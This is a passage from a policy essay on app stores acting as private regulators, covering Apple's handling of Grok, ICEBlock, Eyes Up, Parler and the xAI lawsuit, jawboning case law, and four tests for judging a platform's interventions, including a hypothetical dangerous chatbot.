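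Another worry is that when people see companies protecting them, they become less keen on government protection. Neil Malhotra, Benoît Monin and Michael Tomz tested a similar idea in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2019). In their experiments, even fairly modest voluntary environmental programmes by companies made voters, activists and government officials less inclined to seek strict laws, especially if every company in the industry had joined.

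If people react to AI in the same way, the voluntary White House accord is more likely to give false comfort than an app store's decision about one app, because six large companies signed the accord together and in public. Apple's negotiations with xAI can't have reassured anyone at the time, because Apple kept them private.

Companies may also try to shift responsibility to other companies. Sonia Livingstone, who studies children and the internet at the London School of Economics, told Stokel-Walker that she had seen "a kind of passing of the buck" over who should check children's ages. Social networks don't want legal liability or a check that puts off new users, so they have tried to hand the job to phone makers. In early 2025, Meta, X and Snap praised a South Dakota bill that would have made app stores verify ages, according to New America's *App Stores vs. Platforms* (2025). That February,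 Apple argued that the duty belonged to apps, Brandstätter and Figueiredo reported in *Apple says age verification responsibility falls on apps, platforms, not app stores* (2025).

Apple reasonably argues that most apps don't need to know a user's age. Veale also thinks the companies are shifting responsibility to each other, but he thinks forcing every app to build its own age check would be expensive and produce a confusing mix of systems. Still, each company favors the answer that costs it least. A platform may stop offering protection if it becomes expensive, and only a law can require it to continue.

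### When officials ask for a removal

A government can also use a platform's power. ICEBlock, an iPhone app with more than 1.1 million users, let people anonymously report where they had just seen agents of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations. On October 2, 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi demanded that Apple remove the app, and Apple did so that day.

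Officials had a safety argument. In September, a gunman had killed two immigrants at an ICE office in Dallas, apparently while aiming at agents. Thubron reports in *Apple pulled the ICEBlock app, now its creator is suing the government* that the FBI said he had searched his phone for tracking apps, including ICEBlock. A live map of officers could help somebody ambush them. But the search doesn't establish that he used the app, and he didn't need one to find an office with a fixed address.

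Software developer Tsai (2025), in *ICEBlock Removed From the App Store*, was surprised that Apple had not removed ICEBlock sooner, because it already refused apps that warn of drink-driving checkpoints, and he believed those apps were also legal. This is some evidence that Apple was following its usual practice and not merely obeying Bondi. Tsai also pointed out that ICEBlock had no website or Android version, so its removal from the App Store would eventually put an end to the app.

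The senators who contrasted ICEBlock with Grok didn't distinguish between Apple's and Google's app stores. Google never carried ICEBlock, but it removed at least four similar apps, including Red Dot. Raskin (2026), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, complained about these removals in a letter to Google's chief executive. Google said when it removed the apps that the Justice Department hadn't contacted it, although Bondi later claimed credit for removals at both companies.

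The clearest court ruling concerns Eyes Up, an app for sharing videos of ICE operations. WRTV's *Federal judge rules in favor of Indiana man who launched app* reported that Apple reviewed the app in August 2025 and found no breach of its rule against "defamatory, discriminatory, or mean-spirited content". Apple removed the app under the same rule in October, after hearing from law enforcement. The app's creator, Mark Hodges, sued federal officials in February 2026. In April, Judge Jorge Alonso ruled that the officials had probably violated the First Amendment by demanding the removal and hinting at prosecution.

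Lawyers call this jawboning. *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives* (Goldman, 2026) defines it as government coercion to suppress constitutionally protected speech. The Supreme Court ruled on an early example in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). A Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors lists of titles it considered unfit for young people and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. The distributors stopped selling those titles, and the court held that the state had censored the books even though it had banned nothing. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the court confirmed that an official may try to persuade a company but may not threaten it into punishing somebody else's speech.

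Proving a threat is usually harder. Also in 2024, in Murthy v. Missouri, the Supreme Court rejected a suit over the Biden administration's pressure on social networks because the plaintiffs couldn't trace the removal of their posts to that pressure. Calvert (2026), in *Free Speech, Jawboning, and Aaron v. Bondi*, treats the ICEBlock dispute as a test of both 2024 rulings. Bondi made Hodges's case unusually easy by boasting in public about what she did. A more discreet official might never be found out, because Apple doesn't have to tell a developer which agency called or what it said.

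The government agreed in November 2026 to make the order permanent. Federal officials may take no action, "formal or informal, to demand or pressure" Apple to suppress Eyes Up, according to Singh, in *Free speech nonprofit says US to end efforts to curb Facebook group*. But the judge couldn't make Apple restore the app, because Apple has the right to choose what it carries. Goldman concludes that the government had effectively won already, since Apple had kept the app out of its store for months. He also condemns Apple for giving in without resisting. ICEBlock's creator, Joshua Aaron, has sued separately, and the government denies in that case that its officials' remarks amounted to a threat, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Aaron v. Bondi*.

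The senators' letter about Grok was also an attempt by officials to get an app removed. iDrop News' *Is Apple's 'Safe' App Store a Myth?* read it as a veiled threat to Apple's control of the iPhone. But unlike Bondi, who was attorney general, the three senators can't prosecute anyone. They were also complaining about images that were often illegal to make or share, while Bondi's demand concerned reporting on the public activities of the police, which is largely protected speech. Nobody can rely on officials to limit their demands to illegal material, though. If stores become the usual way to restrict dangerous chatbots, an administration could use the same channel against a chatbot whose political answers it dislikes, and cite safety as the reason.

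### Parler

In January 2021, three platforms cut off Parler, a lightly moderated social network, something the US government probably could not have done itself. After supporters of President Trump stormed the Capitol on January 6, people used Parler to call for more violence. Google removed the app on January 8. Apple gave Parler a day to produce a moderation plan, then removed the app on January 9. Amazon stopped hosting the network about a day later.

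The platforms' defenders can point out that people had died, the new president's inauguration was less than two weeks away, and the companies acted faster than any court. They can also point out that losing the app stores did not silence anyone, since Parler still had a website. Amazon's decision was far more drastic because it took the whole network offline for about a month. Parler sued, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service.

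Prosecutors could charge people who incited immediate violence, but the First Amendment would almost certainly have prevented officials from closing the entire network. That limit was deliberate, so the platforms' intervention was not a response to failed government. It is still disturbing that a few companies could together do what the constitution forbids the state to do. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, made a similar objection through her spokesman when Twitter banned Trump the same week. She thought legislators, not the managers of social networks, should set the limits of free speech.

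Apple readmitted Parler in May 2021 after Parler had strengthened its moderation, much as Apple later kept Grok after xAI improved its filters. Google didn't readmit Parler until September 2022, so for 16 months two companies with similar rules treated the same network differently. Opponents can reasonably call that arbitrary, but it also meant that one company's judgement didn't bind everybody.

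### Apple as reviewer and business partner

Uneven enforcement looks worse when the enforcer has something to gain from it. Apple builds OpenAI's ChatGPT into the iPhone's operating system, and it also reviews Grok, a competitor of ChatGPT, for its app store. xAI and its sister company X Corp sued Apple and OpenAI in August 2025, seeking billions of dollars. They claimed the arrangement between Apple and OpenAI shut out competitors and gave Apple a reason not to feature Grok in its store.

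Apple replied that the deal was "expressly not exclusive" and that it intended to work with other chatbots, according to Dawn's *Apple, OpenAI ask US judge to dismiss Musk’s suit over AI competition*. BGR's *Apple Asks Judge To Dismiss Elon Musk's xAI Lawsuit* reported that Apple also argued that no law required it to treat every AI app the same. That may be right under antitrust law, but it is an awkward position for a company that also wants the public to trust it as a neutral judge of which AI apps are safe.

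A federal judge let the case continue in November 2025 without giving his reasons, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Apple Lose Bid to Toss Musk xAI Suit Over Competition* (2025). Katz reported in *Elon Musk’s X, SpaceXAI Resolve Apple Antitrust Claims* (2026) that Musk's companies permanently dropped their claims against Apple on September 14, 2026, but kept those against OpenAI. The companies haven't disclosed any terms, so the public doesn't know whether Apple promised anything about how it would treat Grok.

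No court decided whether Apple had favoured OpenAI, and the public evidence is thin. DeepSeek and Perplexity, which also compete with ChatGPT, both reached the top of the App Store's charts after Apple's deal with OpenAI, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk's X Corp and SpaceXAI just moved to dismiss their lawsuit*. Apple therefore probably wasn't suppressing all of OpenAI's competitors, but it could still have treated Grok worse.

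Apple warned xAI about sexual images while xAI was suing it in this case. The images were reason enough for a warning, but Apple might have been tempted to be harsh because of the lawsuit, or lenient to avoid giving xAI another grievance. Outsiders couldn't judge whether either happened, because they learned of the warning only when NBC News obtained Apple's letter months later. Publishing its reasons at the time would have protected both Apple and the public.

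Europe's Digital Markets Act might deal with such conflicts. It restricts how the largest technology companies use their control over others, and it lists virtual assistants among the services the European Commission can regulate. The Commission has never designated a virtual assistant, according to Constantin (2026), in *xAI dismisses its Apple claims, with no terms disclosed*. In April 2026, the Commission concluded the act was "well-suited" to AI and needed no amendment. Until it uses that part of the act, the main check on how Apple chooses between assistants is a private lawsuit that the parties can settle in secret.

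### What an intervention proves about government

These cases do not show that platforms act only where government has failed. In 2018, Apple removed the blogging site Tumblr from its app store because Tumblr hosted images of child sexual abuse, and it readmitted the app after a clean-up. Such images had long been illegal, so Apple was helping to enforce an existing public rule.

A simple calculation shows how little an intervention proves by itself. Suppose platforms step in on 70% of occasions when government has failed and on 60% of occasions when it has a working rule. (Both figures are invented.) If government fails half the time, the probability that it has failed, given that a platform stepped in, is

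(0.5 × 0.7) ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 54%.

The platform's intervention raises the estimated probability that public rules are failing only from 50% to 54%. It would be much stronger evidence if platforms rarely acted when public rules were working, but in other industries private and public checks routinely operate side by side.

Steam boilers, which often exploded in the nineteenth century, are a good example from insurance. From 1866, the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent inspectors to the factories it insured and could refuse to cover a dangerous boiler. Massachusetts adopted detailed boiler safety rules only in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory killed 58 people. In many American states, insurers' inspectors still carry out the checks the law requires. Private protection didn't remove the need for law or prevent it, but the state took four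 decades to catch up. Governments shouldn't wait for a comparable disaster with an engineered virus before they act.

Product certification works in a similar way. Private laboratories such as UL test electrical products, and shops may refuse to sell products without a laboratory's mark. The US government also requires employers to use equipment that a recognised laboratory has approved. The laboratories have the expertise, but a federal agency decides which ones qualify and can withdraw its recognition.

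Federal law limits an American's losses from unauthorised credit card charges to $50, and Visa and Mastercard add their own rules to prevent fraud. Card networks can also go beyond the law or respond to pressure from officials. In 2015, an Illinois sheriff demanded that both networks stop serving Backpage, a classifieds site where people advertised prostitution, and they did so within days. A federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop pressuring them. In 2018, federal authorities seized the site through the criminal courts. The sheriff may have been right about Backpage, but the later seizure gave its owners a chance to defend themselves before a judge.

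These comparisons suggest judging protection by platforms on whether a public rule existed, whether anyone enforced it, and whether a public body could overrule the private company. A court or regulator should be able to order a platform to act against an illegal product that it tolerates, and to correct a platform that unfairly excludes a lawful one. American judges have little power to correct unfair exclusions, as Hodges found out. EU law requires app stores to give developers reasons for removing an app and to run a complaints system. Developers can then go to an independent dispute body, although its decisions aren't binding.

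### Four tests for a platform that acts as protector

Four tests are useful for judging a platform's intervention: whether the platform can detect the harm, whether it applies published rules equally to its own products and everyone else's, whether people can appeal, and whether a public authority backs the decision. The table applies these tests to Apple's handling of BlueMail and Grok, and to a hypothetical chatbot that helps people make weapons.

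| Test | BlueMail | Grok | Weapons chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the store detect the harm? | Partly | Yes for public images, mostly no for private ones | Not without outside experts |
| Does it apply published rules equally? | Doubtful | Doubtful | Only if built-in assistants face the same rule |
| Can people appeal? | Yes, to Apple | The developer can, the people in the pictures can't | Yes, but after suspension |
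| Does a public authority stand behind it? | No, and it hardly matters | Yes, but slowly | Barely, in the United States |

Apple's reviewers could try BlueMail's writing feature and ask about its filter, but they couldn't foresee everything ChatGPT might write. Blix's complaint that similar apps had no age restriction, together with Lensa's 4+ rating, suggests that Apple wasn't treating apps alike. Blix appealed, and Apple approved its update within days, which limited the damage from a doubtful decision. No law required email apps to filter AI drafts for children, but leaving such a minor risk to parents and app stores isn't a failure of government.

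Grok is a harder case. The pictures on X were easy to find, though Apple couldn't see what users of the separate Grok app made in private. Apple removed 28 small undressing apps but gave xAI several chances to fix Grok, a much larger app. A store could justify this difference by saying it gives more time to apps with many legitimate uses, but it would have to publish that rule and apply it equally to small developers of general-purpose apps. xAI could also contest Apple's decisions by submitting new versions, while a woman whose picture Grok had altered had no comparable way to challenge the decision to keep the app.

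Public authorities backed the demand for change, but most were slow. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline for removing such images didn't apply until May 2026, and California's investigation was still open in September, eight months after the scandal. But Indonesia showed that a government can act within days if its law allows it to block a service. The platforms' power was valuable in this case because it covered the delay by most governments. That delay is a reason to give regulators faster emergency powers rather than leave the job with Apple.

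Suppose a small company removes the refusals from an open-weight model and sells it as a chatbot through the App Store. A biosecurity laboratory then finds that the chatbot can correct an amateur's mistakes in growing a dangerous virus. Apple would be very unlikely to discover this in a 13-minute review, but it could act as soon as it received the laboratory's report.

It would then have to decide whether to suspend the app before it knew for certain that the report was right. Suppose a month's suspension costs the company and its users $1 million, and the disaster would cost $100 billion. If removing the app eliminated the danger, suspension would be worthwhile as long as the chance of disaster that month was at least

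$1 million ÷ $100 billion = 1 in 100,000.

But if most attackers could use the company's website instead, and removal stopped only 2% of the danger, the chance would have to be at least 1 in 2,000. A rumour wouldn't justify that estimate, though a detailed report from a competent laboratory might. Apple should therefore act on a credible report and let the developer appeal afterwards. The appeal should go to experts outside Apple who can examine the evidence in confidence, because publishing proof that the chatbot works would help attackers.

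Equal treatment would also require Apple to examine its own products. The ChatGPT features in the iPhone are part of the operating system, not a separate app that a reviewer can reject. If Apple demanded a safety audit from the small company, it should demand equally good evidence from OpenAI and its own engineers. Otherwise the safety rule would also give Apple's partner an advantage.

Public authority is the weakest point. California's and New York's safety laws impose duties on companies that train frontier models, so they probably wouldn't cover a small company that only modified another company's model. Federal criminal law covers people who knowingly help with a biological weapon, but careless sellers may not have known they were helping. It isn't clear which US agency could quickly order the app, the website and the hosted copies offline, and Apple controls only the app.

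If a chatbot gave detailed help with a weapon of mass murder and only an app store were in a position to act, the store should remove it. The absence of a public rule would still be a government failure. The constitution prevented a government ban on Parler, but a legislature has far more room to restrict this kind of help, and developers have been publishing warnings about the danger for years.
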